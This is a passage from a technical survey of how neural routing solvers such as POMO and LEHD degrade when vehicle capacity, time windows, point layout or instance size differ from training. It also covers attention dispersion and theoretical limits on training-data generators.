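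The LKH3 reference probably accounts for much of this apparent loss of two points or more from the −0.93% on standard instances. The mildest demand pattern, with demands concentrated around 5, raises the gap by 2.1 points for POMO and 2.0 for both ELG and MixRoute. A Gaussian layout with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is close to uniform, raises it by the same amounts. Solvers of different designs are unlikely to lose the same amount on two small, unrelated changes. All the gaps would increase together like this if LKH3 came about two percentage points closer to the optimum on these test sets than on the uniform one.

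LEHD seems not to fit this explanation, since its gap is 2.77% on uniform instances and 2.61% with demands around 5. But its gaps are only 0.33% on explosion instances and 0.15% on implosion instances, so its uniform figure may be unusually high. The spread among the five demand patterns is a more reliable measure of the effect of demands. For POMO, that spread is 0.6 percentage points, which is small compared with the effect of an uneven layout.

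### Vehicle capacity

Capacity has a much larger effect. A CVRP solver receives a customer's demand $d_i$ and the vehicle capacity $Q$ as a single ratio, $d_i/Q$, so a larger vehicle changes the input in the same way as smaller orders. With the usual demands, the average ratio is 0.25 at $Q = 20$, 0.10 at the training value of 50 and 0.02 at 250.

Changing the capacity also changes the shape of good solutions. The 100 customers have a total demand of about 500, which usually takes about ten routes. They need at least 25 short routes at $Q = 20$ and only two or three long ones at $Q = 250$, where the problem is close to a TSP.

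Yi and colleagues found that POMO's gap was 3.88% at a capacity of 20, 1.98% at 80, 5.86% at 120, 18.04% at 200 and 27.46% at 250. The family average in their main results, 8.34%, obscures how much the gap varies with capacity. LEHD's gap stayed between 2.80% and 5.60% over the same range.

Unfamiliar input values alone cannot explain POMO's losses. At $Q = 20$, six of the nine possible demands give a demand-to-capacity ratio above the training range, and at $Q = 250$ four of the nine give a ratio below it. More inputs are out of range with small vehicles, yet POMO does far worse with large ones. The long routes that large vehicles allow seem to be the greater difficulty.

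Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems*, tested a wider range of capacities. They ran each of several published networks, all trained at a capacity of 50, with greedy decoding on seven sets of 10,000 uniform instances. The sets differed only in capacity. The gaps are relative to HGS. BQ, like LEHD, does most of its computation in the decoder.

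| Capacity | Attention Model | POMO | ELG | BQ | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.16% | 20.26% | 10.44% | 18.02% | 36.56% |
| 50 (training) | 7.66% | 3.66% | 5.24% | 3.25% | 4.22% |
| 100 | 12.85% | 11.17% | 10.91% | 3.48% | 4.87% |
| 200 | 21.63% | 22.45% | 18.70% | 4.53% | 4.18% |
| 300 | 26.26% | 29.56% | 22.81% | 6.53% | 5.78% |
| 400 | 25.35% | 30.80% | 21.84% | 6.54% | 4.92% |
| 500 | 27.23% | 34.12% | 24.05% | 8.16% | 6.82% |

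Doubling the vehicle capacity triples POMO's gap, even though the customers' positions and demands come from the same generator it was trained on. BQ and LEHD are robust to large vehicles, and LEHD's gap is slightly smaller at a capacity of 200 than at its training capacity. With very small vehicles, they are no more robust than the other models. LEHD's gap of 36.56% is among the worst results in the table, whereas MDAM, a variant of the Attention Model with several decoders, has a gap of 7.47% at the same capacity.

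At a capacity of 10, a vehicle serves about two customers, so choosing which customers to pair probably matters more than the order of visits. A customer with a demand of 9 can share a vehicle only with a customer whose demand is 1, and poor pairing wastes space and adds trips to the depot. A network trained on routes of ten customers has had little training in this kind of packing.

### When a constraint turns one problem into another

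Luo and colleagues explain the losses by comparing the CVRP with two other problems on the same points. One is the TSP. The other is the open vehicle routing problem, in which vehicles need not return to the depot. To measure how similar two problems $A$ and $B$ are, they convert a near-optimal solution of each into a valid solution of the other and see how much length this adds:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \left(1 - \frac{|L_B(A) - L_B|}{L_B}\right)\left(1 - \frac{|L_A(B) - L_A|}{L_A}\right)$$

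Here $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the best solutions found for each problem, and $L_B(A)$ is the length of $A$'s solution after its conversion for $B$. At a capacity of 500, the CVRP solutions average 7.87 in length and the TSP tours 7.80. Adding the necessary depot visits to a TSP tour gives a length of 7.98, and joining a CVRP solution into a single tour gives 7.83. The similarity is therefore about 0.986 × 0.996, or 98.2%.

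The similarity to the TSP is only 53.5% at the training capacity of 50, and 25.5% at a capacity of 10. The similarity to the open problem instead falls as capacity rises, from 97.5% at 10 to 74.1% at 500. A solver trained at 50 therefore learns a problem some way from both extremes.

If this explanation is right, then at each extreme a network trained on the neighbouring problem should beat the networks trained on the CVRP, and it does. On CVRP instances with a capacity of 500, POMO had a gap of 2.5% when trained on the TSP and 34.12% when trained on the CVRP. Even optimal TSP tours are 1.4% too long after the conversion, so more than half of the 2.5% gap may be unavoidable for a TSP solver. At a capacity of 10, POMO had a gap of 1.9% when trained on the open problem and 20.26% when trained on the CVRP.

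The comparison at 500 is more convincing. A TSP network has never processed a demand or a capacity, so its success must come from having learned to build long tours. The network for the open problem had trained at a capacity of 10, the same as in the test. It may have done well because the problems are similar or because its training used the same small capacity, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

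The same figures suggest why new layouts degrade results less on the CVRP than on the TSP. At a capacity of 50, the average CVRP solution is 15.55 long, about twice the length of a TSP tour through the same points. Much of that distance is travel to and from the depot, which any valid solution must include. The same number of bad local choices therefore adds a smaller percentage to the total length.

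To measure how much of the loss came from the training data, Luo and colleagues trained their own LEHD-type network twice, once with every capacity at 50 and once with capacities drawn at random between 10 and 500. Training at random capacities reduced the gap from 45.64% to 1.88% at a capacity of 10 and from 7.29% to 1.25% at 500. This design can therefore handle small vehicles when its training includes them. A network trained only at a capacity of 10 would presumably do at least as well there as one trained on the whole range, so at least 43 of the 45.64 points are degradation.

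The broader training made the network slightly worse near the original capacity, where the gap rose from 3.72% to 4.51% at 50 and from 4.21% to 4.69% at 100. This may be because only about a tenth of the random capacities are between 50 and 100, so the network saw far fewer such instances than before. Luo and colleagues suspect instead that different capacities pull the weights in conflicting directions. They support this with a test in which the network had three separate final modules, each responsible for a third of the capacity range, and the gap at 50 fell to 3.82%. The modules also add layers, though, so part of the improvement may come from a larger network.

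### Time windows

Relaxing the time windows has a similar effect to enlarging the vehicles. Luo and colleagues multiplied the width of every window by a factor $\alpha$, keeping its midpoint fixed, and also adjusted the service times. Very wide windows hardly constrain the routes, so the CVRPTW approaches the ordinary CVRP. The similarity between the two problems is 9.9% at $\alpha = 0.2$, 25.7% at the standard width, 79.0% at $\alpha = 3$ and 96.3% at $\alpha = 5$.

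POMO trained at the standard window width had a gap of 11.39% at that width. The gap rose to 14.95% when the windows shrank to a fifth of their width, and to 33.56% when they were three times as wide. Wider windows allow more valid routes and much shorter solutions, which this network failed to find. A second POMO network, trained on widths from nearly zero to three times the standard, had gaps of 9.80% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 12.40% at $\alpha = 2.5$, where the original network had 27.34%. At the standard width, it was about one percentage point worse than the original. Both networks were weak to begin with, after only ten million training instances, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to how a well-trained solver would perform.

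Yi and colleagues separate three properties of the time windows: their width, their time of day and their relation to the customers' positions. The relation to position comes from the standard generator, which computes the start of a window partly from the customer's distance to the depot, so distant customers tend to have late windows. A network can learn to rely on this pattern, although nothing in the routing problem requires it. One of the seven tests removes only this link. Others make the windows very wide or very tight, or concentrate them in the evening, around midday or in two waves.

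In this benchmark, POMO's gap was 3.57% on standard CVRPTW instances and averaged 7.73% after changes in width. It rose less on new layouts, to 5.86% on clusters and 5.02% on stripes. The results for the time of day are hard to use because HGS had a limit of ten seconds and probably found poor solutions to these instances, since a version of LEHD trained on varied constraints had a gap to HGS of 19.39% on standard instances but −4.70% on these.

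### Training on clusters instead of uniform points

Training at random capacities covers the standard case as well as the new ones. Askari and colleagues made a starker change and replaced uniform training data with clustered data altogether. They kept each solver's design and training method and tested the resulting networks on seven kinds of TSP instances with 100 cities, with one greedy tour per instance:

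| Test layout | POMO, uniform training | POMO, clustered training | LEHD, uniform training | LEHD, clustered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 7.00% | 2.61% | 1.49% | 0.45% |
| Expansion | 4.59% | 3.86% | 5.16% | 1.09% |
| Mixed | 4.77% | 4.66% | 1.03% | 1.41% |
| Explosion | 2.12% | 2.75% | 0.63% | 0.75% |
| Grid | 0.90% | 3.20% | 0.56% | 0.85% |
| Implosion | 0.87% | 3.06% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
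| Uniform | 0.85% | 3.18% | 0.57% | 0.85% |

Training POMO on clustered instances cuts its gap by more than half on clustered layouts and slightly on expansion layouts, but adds more than two percentage points on uniform, grid and implosion layouts. The average gap over the seven rows rises from 3.0% to 3.3%. If the retrained POMO had too little training, a longer run would increase the gains and reduce the losses.

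The trade-off is much smaller for LEHD. Its gap falls by two thirds on clusters and by four fifths on expansion, and rises by at most 0.4 points elsewhere. The average gap falls from 1.4% to 0.9%, but only because of the expansion layout. Over the other six layouts, the average is about 0.8% before and 0.9% after.

Still, the expansion result is striking because clustered data reduced a failure on a different layout. An optimal tour visits the outermost points, those on the convex hull, in their order around the hull. Half of LEHD's tours on expansion instances broke this rule after uniform training, compared with 5% after clustered training. Clustered data may have helped because these instances resemble clusters, if an empty strip divides their points into groups. However, LEHD had a gap of only 0.64% on the different expansion layouts of Yi and colleagues without training on any clustered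 data.

The table also shows that moving from uniform training points to clustered test points does more harm than the reverse. On clusters, a network trained on uniform points is worse than the specialist by 4.4 points for POMO and 1.0 for LEHD. On uniform points, a network trained on clusters is worse than the specialist by 2.3 and 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues measured the second direction for POMO with a much larger decoding budget and found a difference of 0.8 points. The asymmetry may arise because a clustered instance contains fairly even patches as well as long jumps between groups, whereas good tours through uniform points contain few long jumps. Training on clusters would then prepare a solver better for uniform points than training on uniform points would for clusters.

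In tests by Askari and colleagues, clustered training improved POMO on all seven distributions at 500 cities, five times the training size, but made it worse on four of them at 100 cities. Their statement that it improved POMO on all the distributions they tested therefore does not hold at 100 cities.

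## Changing the number of customers

POMO and similar models accept any number of customers because they apply the same weights to each one. A network trained on instances with 100 customers can therefore produce routes for 1,000 without modification. Even if the generator still places customers uniformly over the same square, the larger instances come from a different distribution.

### More points in the same square

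Take one of $n$ uniform points and draw a disc of radius $r$ around it. The disc contains none of the other points with probability of about $e^{-n\pi r^2}$, so the average distance to the nearest neighbour is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-n\pi r^2}\,dr = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

This distance falls from 0.05 at $n = 100$ to 0.016 at $n = 1{,}000$. The average edge of an optimal tour shrinks in the same proportion, from about 0.078 to 0.023.

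In *From Comparison to Selection*, Lassoued, Tertia and colleagues (2026) measured which properties of CVRP instances change with size. The average nearest-neighbour distance fell from 0.124 with 20 customers to 0.075 with 50 and 0.052 with 100. These values are slightly higher than the formula gives because points near the edge of the square have neighbours on one side only. The average distance between two customers and the average distance to the depot both stayed at 0.52, and the average demand did not change.

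Locally, a large uniform instance resembles a small one at a reduced scale. Cutting out a tenth of the area of a 1,000-point instance and enlarging it about 3.2 times gives an ordinary uniform instance with about 100 points. Nearest neighbour only compares distances with each other, so scale doesn't affect its choices. The Attention Model and POMO take raw coordinates as input, and on the large instance they have to distinguish neighbours three times closer together than is usual in their training data.

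In the CVRP, more customers need more routes unless vehicle capacity also grows. Lassoued and colleagues kept the capacity at 30, so total demand rose from 3.3 vehicle loads at 20 customers to 16.7 at 100. Researchers more commonly increase the capacity as instances grow, which means the model faces a change in capacity as well as in size.

### Early experiments

Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2020) ran the first controlled experiments on this problem in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization*. A network that learned directly from 12.8 million instances of 200 cities needed about 500 hours to train and still did worse than furthest insertion, a simple classical heuristic that repeatedly adds the city furthest from the partial tour. They therefore trained small networks on small instances and tested them on instances of 10 to 200 cities, in steps of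 ten.

Networks trained on 20 cities failed on large instances, and networks trained on 100 did poorly on very small ones, which almost any other method solves easily. Only the network trained on 100 cities beat the furthest insertion heuristic on 200-city instances. Training on a mix of sizes from 20 to 50 cities kept performance steady within that range but did no better on larger instances than training on 50 cities alone.

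Joshi and colleagues then changed one component at a time. Their encoder was a graph neural network, which passes information between linked cities. In most of the experiments they linked every city to the nearest 20% of the others, so a city has about 10 neighbours in a 50-city instance and 40 in a 200-city one. If the network adds up the neighbours' contributions, the total grows with the size of the instance. Networks that did this generalised worse than networks that ignored the neighbours. Taking the average or the maximum instead avoided the problem.

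Batch normalisation caused a similar failure. The standard version rescales the network's internal values with a mean and variance stored during training, which are wrong for instances of other sizes. On large instances, networks that used it did worse than networks without normalisation, but recomputing the mean and variance on the test instances helped.

The choice between sum, average and maximum made no difference at sizes from 20 to 50, so a test at the training size would have given no reason to prefer one. Joshi and colleagues also linked each city to a fixed number of neighbours, which keeps the network's statistics constant, but the networks generalised no better than when every city was linked to every other. Linking each city to a fixed share of the other cities did help, possibly because information then crosses small and large instances in the same number of steps.

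Liu and colleagues measured the loss against specialists. They trained POMO and DACT on 50 points, tested them on 100, and compared them with the same solvers trained on 100:

| Solver and layout | Trained on 50 points | Trained on 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| POMO, uniform | 0.67% | 0.13% |
| POMO, clustered | 0.68% | 0.14% |
| DACT, uniform | 27.54% | 0.66% |
| DACT, clustered | 21.46% | 1.22% |

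Doubling the number of points degraded POMO by 0.54 percentage points on both clustered and uniform layouts. DACT became almost useless, although it had been excellent at its training size of 50 points. Its gap on uniform instances of that size was 0.017%, compared with 0.119% for POMO without the rotated copies. DACT may have failed so badly because its network encodes each point's position in the current tour, and a tour of 100 points is twice as long as any it had trained on. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

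### Recent results by size

By 2026 the usual test runs from 100 to 1,000 cities. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Foresight*, compared published solvers that had all trained on instances of 100 cities. On uniform TSP instances, the gaps were:

| Solver | 100 cities | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.13% | 1.53% | 22.19% | 40.57% |
| ELG | 0.23% | 1.40% | 7.22% | 11.43% |
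| INViT | 1.86% | 3.50% | 5.27% | 6.31% |
| LEHD | 0.56% | 0.82% | 1.75% | 3.56% |

POMO is the best of the four at 100 cities and by far the worst at 500. At 1,000 cities, its percentage gap to the optimum is larger than nearest neighbour's at 100. POMO had a larger decoding budget than LEHD and INViT, since it used multi-start decoding on eight copies while they each built one greedy tour.

These are raw gaps, with no models trained specifically on 1,000 cities for comparison, so some of the increase may reflect harder instances. OR-Tools, Google's general-purpose optimisation package, involves no training, yet its gap rose from 2.4% to 4.9% over the same range, even with far more time per instance. An increase of about that size is small compared with POMO's 40 percentage points but similar to LEHD's 3.

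On TSPLIB, size and layout change together. Jiang and colleagues report these gaps:

| TSPLIB instances | POMO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 cities | 0.79% | 1.06% |
| 100–200 | 2.42% | 2.31% |
| 200–500 | 13.41% | 4.37% |
| 500–1,000 | 31.68% | 8.73% |
| Over 1,000 | 63.81% | 13.91% |

The uniform results help separate the effects of size and layout. On TSPLIB instances with 500 to 1,000 cities, POMO's gap lies between its gaps on uniform instances of 500 and 1,000 cities, so size alone could account for it. LEHD's gap of 8.73% is more than twice its gap on uniform instances of 1,000 cities, so most of its loss must have a cause other than size, and layout is the obvious candidate.

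Changes in layout and size also seem to worsen each other's effects. On explosion instances with 100 cities, LEHD does about as well as on uniform ones. With 1,000 cities, Jiang and colleagues found a gap of 6.40% on explosion instances and 3.56% on uniform ones. The papers may generate explosion instances differently, but a test at 100 cities could easily miss a weakness that appears at 1,000.

For the CVRP, POMO's gap rises from 0.69% at 100 customers to 128.89% at 1,000, and LEHD's rises from 3.75% to 7.51%. The reference solutions show that these instances differ in more than size. LKH3's solutions average 37.2 in length with 500 customers and 37.1 with 1,000, and twice as many customers cannot normally be served over the same distance unless the vehicles are larger. When Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026) kept the capacity at 50 in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*,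 the reference length rose from 62 to 121. POMO already does badly with large vehicles at 100 customers, so its 128.89% gap does not measure the effect of size alone.

In the X set of CVRPLib, depots, demands and layouts vary among both the small and the large instances. *Improving Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing with Locally Augmented Preferences and Representation Disentanglement* (2026) tests a solver for many routing variants on this set, after training it only on instances with 100 customers. The average gap was 3.7% on instances with up to 250 customers, 5.7% on mid-sized ones and 8.2% on the largest. This was the best result among the learned solvers compared.

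### From large to small

Performance also falls when instances shrink. Lassoued and colleagues trained the Attention Model separately on 20, 50 and 100 customers and tested each network at all three sizes, with the capacity fixed. The table gives the extra route length compared with the specialist for the test size:

| Trained on | Tested on 20 | Tested on 50 | Tested on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 customers | 0% | 2.18% | 5.23% |
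| 50 customers | 2.61% | 0% | 0.55% |
| 100 customers | 7.77% | 1.58% | 0% |

For every pair of sizes, degradation is greater going from the larger size to the smaller than the other way round. The specialists may account for part of this asymmetry. Learned solvers tend to be further from the optimum at larger sizes, even when trained at those sizes. In the tests of Liu and colleagues, POMO without rotated copies had a gap of 0.12% at 50 points and 0.36% at 100. Because a weaker specialist is easier to match, the same quality of routing would be measured as less degradation at 100 customers than at 20.

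One of the alternative encoders that Lassoued and colleagues tested weights all other customers equally. With it, the loss from 20 to 100 customers fell from 5.23% to 2.17%, but only because the new encoder's specialist was worse. Its routes were longer than the original network's, at 25.71 compared with 25.41. When trained on 50 customers, this design even beat its own specialist on 100 customers by 1.29%.

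Lassoued and colleagues attribute some of the loss in moving to fewer customers to the average of all embeddings, which the decoder uses at every step as a summary of the instance. This average varies less between instances when it covers more points. If the embeddings were independent, its variance would be five times smaller with 100 customers than with 20, and the measured variance was 3.5 to 5 times smaller. A network trained on 100 customers therefore receives nearly the same summary for every training instance, and with 20 customers it receives values far outside that range.

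Replacing the plain average with a learned summary reduced the loss from 100 to 20 customers from 7.77% to about 6.9%. The summary therefore seems to matter, but most of the loss remains. The evidence is not very strong, because a simpler learned summary increased the loss by 1.3 points, and differences of this size could partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

### Why attention spreads out

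The best-known explanation for the loss on larger instances concerns the softmax weights with which the attention layers mix information from different points. Suppose that every score that goes into the softmax lies between $-C$ and $C$. The largest possible weight arises when one point has the score $C$ and the other $n-1$ points all have $-C$:

$$w_{\max} = \frac{e^{C}}{e^{C} + (n-1)e^{-C}} = \frac{e^{2C}}{e^{2C} + n - 1}.$$

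For $C = 2$, this is 0.36 with 100 points and 0.05 with 1,000. With 1,000 points, a layer can therefore take at most about a twentieth of its information from one important neighbour, down from about a third with 100. The rest comes from points that should hardly matter, however low their scores are.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove the general result that if the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than a constant $\delta$, each of the $n$ softmax weights lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$, so all of them shrink in proportion to $1/n$. They also trained a single attention layer to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. At those sizes it put nearly all its weight on the right item, but as the sets grew, the weight spread more evenly across the items.

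The result depends on the scores staying within fixed limits. Veličković and colleagues show that they do throughout a standard attention network if the inputs come from a finite set of values. Their proof also covers coordinates in the unit square, because it requires only that the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region. The limits could still be so wide that the bound has no practical effect. In two language models they examined, the spread between the highest and lowest scores averaged a little under 6. With a spread of 6, the largest possible weight would be 0.80 at 100 points and 0.29 at 1,000.

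The bound has no practical effect on the last step of the Attention Model, where the scores for the next point lie between −10 and 10. With $C = 10$, one point can have a probability above 0.999 even among 1,000 candidates, and the maximum possible probability falls to one half only at about 485 million candidates. Masking also reduces $n$ by excluding points already in the tour, and greedy decoding takes the top-scored point whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.1. Dispersion can therefore harm performance only through the earlier layers, where flatter weights blur the information the network later uses to compute its scores.

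Davidovitch and colleagues observed this blurring directly. They trained two encoders on 100-city problems and recorded how attention between cities varied with distance. At 100 cities, both encoders put more attention on nearby cities. At 1,000, only the encoder that first collected information from each city's nearest neighbours still did so; the other, a plain transformer, did not.

*Distance-aware Attention Reshaping* had already reported the same kind of dispersion in routing solvers. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) adjusted the attention scores using the distances between points, without further training, and this considerably improved routes on large CVRPLib instances. The improvement is weaker evidence about the cause, because favouring nearby points might help a network regardless of why it was performing poorly.

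A more specific remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with $n$. *Improving Generalization of Neural Vehicle Routing Problem Solvers* (2024) starts from the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and finds that it grows at least in proportion to $\ln n$. The proposed factor is

$$\lambda_n = \frac{\ln n}{\ln n_{\text{train}}},$$

which is 1 at the training size and 1.5 when a network trained on 100 points solves an instance with 1,000. In the example above, it raises $C$ from 2 to 3 and the largest possible weight from 0.05 to 0.29. Restoring the original 0.36 would take a factor of 1.58, so the correction is close to what the bound requires.

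Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers*, tested the same networks with and without this factor. All had trained on 100 cities:

| Network | 100 cities | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, unscaled | 0.464% | 1.645% | 4.050% |
| 6 layers, scaled | 0.464% | 1.559% | 2.172% |
| 42 layers, unscaled | 0.070% | 0.532% | 1.594% |
| 42 layers, scaled | 0.070% | 0.477% | 0.869% |

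The gap is larger at 1,000 cities than at 100, and scaling removes about half of the increase. Since the weights are identical, this is good evidence that dispersion causes a substantial part of the loss. However, the factor hardly helps at 500 cities, which is odd because the bound tightens steadily as $n$ grows. Perhaps some flattening can occur in the layers before the network starts to choose different cities.

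On the CVRP, Lassoued and colleagues found a smaller benefit. When a network trained on 20 customers was tested on 100, scaling cut the loss from 5.23% to 3.83%, roughly a quarter. They also measured uncertainty as the entropy of the network's final choice. On instances with 100 customers, the network trained on 20 was about twice as uncertain as the one trained on 100. They count this as a sign of dispersion, but on instances with 20 customers the network trained on 100 was the most uncertain. Dispersion predicts the opposite, since a softmax over fewer points is sharper. The networks may simply be more uncertain in their final choice at any unfamiliar size.

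### How far size generalisation has come

The largest single improvement came from heavy-decoder solvers such as LEHD and BQ, which re-encode the remaining points at every step. On 1,000 uniform cities, LEHD's gap is less than a tenth of POMO's. LEHD learns by imitation and POMO by reinforcement learning, and Jiang and colleagues attribute some of LEHD's advantage to imitation, but their results make it doubtful that imitation is enough. SA-DABL also learns from solved instances, and they list it as a change to the training method rather than the architecture, yet its gap at 1,000 cities was 28.4%. In older experiments by Joshi and colleagues, networks trained by reinforcement learning generalised better to larger instances under greedy decoding than those trained by imitation. Re-encoding at every step is the more likely reason for LEHD's advantage.

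Training can still improve such a solver. Jiang and colleagues trained LEHD to predict several cities ahead as well as the next one, then removed the parts that made the extra predictions before testing. The gap fell from 3.56% to 2.85% at 1,000 cities and barely changed at 100. The method did not help at every TSPLIB size, and on instances with 500 to 1,000 cities the gap rose from 8.7% to 15.6%.

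Depth has made a larger difference. In the March 2026 experiments on decoder scaling, Qing Luo and colleagues trained twelve networks on 60 million uniform instances of 100 cities, varying the number of decoder layers from 6 to 42 and the length of the embeddings from 128 to 512. All of them are based on LEHD and use the $\ln n$ factor. With greedy decoding, the gaps included:

| Layers | Embedding length | Weights | 100 cities | 1,000 cities | TSPLIB over 500 |
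|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 1.3 million | 0.464% | 2.172% | 7.249% |
| 6 | 512 | 21.0 million | 0.190% | 1.291% | 4.127% |
| 42 | 128 | 9.0 million | 0.070% | 0.869% | 3.631% |
| 42 | 512 | 143.8 million | 0.035% | 0.576% | 1.942% |

The narrow network with 42 layers beat the wide one with 6 layers at every problem size, despite having fewer than half as many weights. Extra depth helped even without extra weights. A very narrow network with 96 layers and 1.3 million weights had a gap of 0.991% at 1,000 cities, less than half that of the 6-layer network with the same number of weights. But the largest network needed 28 minutes for 128 instances of 1,000 cities, compared with 1.6 minutes for the smallest.

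These deeper networks are also less sensitive to size if the change in the gap is measured in percentage points, but more sensitive if it is measured as a ratio. Between 100 and 1,000 cities, the gap rises by 1.71 percentage points for the smallest network and 0.54 for the largest. But the gap at 1,000 cities is about five times the gap at 100 for the smallest network and sixteen times for the largest, because depth reduced the gap by a larger proportion at the training size than at 1,000. The difference in percentage points matters more to someone who needs short tours.

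Diffusion solvers learn from optimal solutions, which take a lot of computation to find for large instances, so it would be convenient to train them on small ones. Davidovitch and colleagues tested four that had trained on 100 cities. On 500 cities, their gaps ranged from 3.3% to 4.6% in their fastest settings, even after a local search had improved the tours. A solver's performance on one change of size was a poor predictor of its performance on another. GenSCO had the smallest gap of the four when it went from 500 to 1,000 cities, at 0.245%, and the largest when it went from 1,000 to 10,000, at 25%.

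Their own solver, ResizeCO, trains on solved small instances and then continues with reinforcement learning at the target size, where it needs no solutions. As in POMO's training, the baseline is the average length of a group of tours for the same instance, here measured after 2-opt has improved them. The October 2026 results were:

| Change of size | TSP gap | CVRP gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 | 0.329% | 3.18% |
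| 500 to 1,000 | 0.208% | 2.76% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.05% | −0.096% |

For 10,000 customers, its routes were slightly shorter than the reference solutions that HGS had found in 512 hours of computing.

Because ResizeCO has trained on instances of the size it must solve, it is no longer a zero-shot solver, but it is useful for measuring degradation. Without the second stage of training, the same design had a gap of 2.71% on 500 cities, so at least 2.4 percentage points of that gap came from the lack of training on larger instances. Training only on 500 cities, without first training on small instances, gave a gap of 2.29%. The network evidently learned something from 100 cities that carried over to 500, but it needed some training at the new size to make use of it.

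Adapting the solver to instance size helped less with changes in layout. Davidovitch and colleagues trained ResizeCO only on synthetic instances, then also tested it on TSPLIB instances with 400 to 657 cities. The gap was 1.26%, almost four times its gap on uniform instances with 500 cities, even though the TSPLIB test used the best of four samples and the uniform test used only one.

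## What a generator leaves out and how adversarial search finds it

Researchers chose the rings, stripes and larger vehicles in these tests by hand, so they may have missed other instances on which the networks do badly. Some theorists have studied whether every practical generator must leave some instances out. Other researchers have used programs to search for the instances on which a particular network does worst. Both lines of work mostly concern yes-or-no problems, where an answer is either right or wrong.

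### Why correctly labelled data may cover only an easier problem

The best-known theoretical result, from *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020), applies to NP-hard decision problems. The TSP becomes one when the question is whether a map has a tour of length at most $c$. The result concerns generators that output instances together with their correct answers. Such a generator is *efficient* if it runs in polynomial time and *complete* if it can output every possible instance.

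The argument depends on two classes of problems, NP and coNP. A decision problem is in NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. For the TSP question, a tour of length $c$ or less is such a proof. A problem is in coNP if every instance with the answer "no" has such a proof. Nobody knows how to give a short proof for every map whose tours are all longer than $c$, and most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. If any NP-hard problem were in coNP, the two classes would be the same.

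The proof then takes four steps:

1. A generator turns a string of random bits into an instance and its answer. If the generator is efficient, the string is short.
2. Anyone who has the string can run the generator again and check that the same instance and answer come out. The string therefore serves as a short proof of the answer, whether that is "yes" or "no".
3. Every instance the generator can produce has such a proof, so the task of answering these instances lies in both NP and coNP. (The proof only has to exist. The solver never sees it.)
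4. Unless NP = coNP, a task in both classes cannot be NP-hard. The generator therefore misses some instances of the original problem, and those it does produce form an easier one.

How much easier the generated problem is depends on the generator. Yehuda and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a network contains $k$ points that are all linked to each other. This is NP-complete in general, but there is a fast algorithm for networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and a generator might produce only those. They also construct an artificial NP-hard problem for which, whatever efficient generator is used, the first bit of nearly every long instance it produces reveals the answer.

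One experiment trained a network on a problem from database theory, deciding whether one query's results always include another's. An exact program labelled a small set of query pairs, and a series of rewrites turned each pair into 99 more with the same answer. After 15 million training examples, the network answered 94.2% of new pairs from this procedure correctly. Its accuracy was lower on a complete list of 537 million small pairs, and lower still on 250,000 large pairs that had not gone through the rewriting. The large pairs were at the upper end of the training sizes, so size may account for part of the second drop.

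### Does the theorem apply to routing?

The theorem applies only to training data that has correct answers and comes from an efficient generator. The Attention Model and POMO learn by reinforcement, which uses no correct answers, and Yehuda and colleagues explicitly exempt such methods. Solvers that learn by imitation mostly fall outside the theorem too. Concorde supplies correct answers but can take exponential time, so a generator that relies on it is not efficient in the theorem's sense. LKH is fast but does not guarantee the optimal tour. It is hard to name a routing solver whose training data meets both conditions.

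The theorem also concerns exact answers, while a delivery company would accept a tour 1% above the optimum. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently proved that for points in the plane, a polynomial-time algorithm can come within any fixed percentage of the optimal length. In principle, a generator could use such an algorithm to label every possible map with a tour within 1% of the optimum, which would make it both efficient and complete. The known algorithms are far too slow for this in practice, but they show that NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out good training data for the planar TSP. Yehuda and colleagues write that a model trained on efficiently generated data does not learn to approximate the full problem, but their analysis leaves out approximation schemes, and the conclusion does not follow for the planar TSP.

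The larger difficulty is that completeness only requires each instance to have a probability above zero. The uniform generator, which attaches no answers, can produce any layout, but the chance that 100 uniform points all land in two given bands, each 0.04 wide, is $0.08^{100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-110}$. POMO's 50.55% gap was on customers in two such bands. A complete generator can therefore give a solver no useful training on a layout, while an incomplete one may miss only instances that never occur in practice. Average performance depends on how often each kind of instance appears in training and in use, and worst-case theory does not determine those frequencies.

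The theorem is therefore a poor explanation of why POMO degrades on clusters. The experiment with database queries is more relevant because it shows how a test set from the training generator can hide a weakness, which can happen even if NP equals coNP.

### Covering every instance with many solvers

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Learning-Based TSP-Solvers Tend to Be Overly Greedy*, apply the same reasoning to the TSP. They argue that, unless NP = coNP, no efficient generator can produce every instance whose nearest-neighbour density (the share of points joined to their nearest neighbour in the optimal tour) is below a chosen value. Their proof needs it to be NP-hard to decide whether the density is below that value, and they say it is because the density depends on the optimal tour. That dependence does not prove NP-hardness. Whether the optimal tour crosses itself also depends on the optimal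 tour, but the answer is always no unless all the points lie on one line. To complete the proof, someone would have to give a reduction from a known NP-hard problem to the density question.

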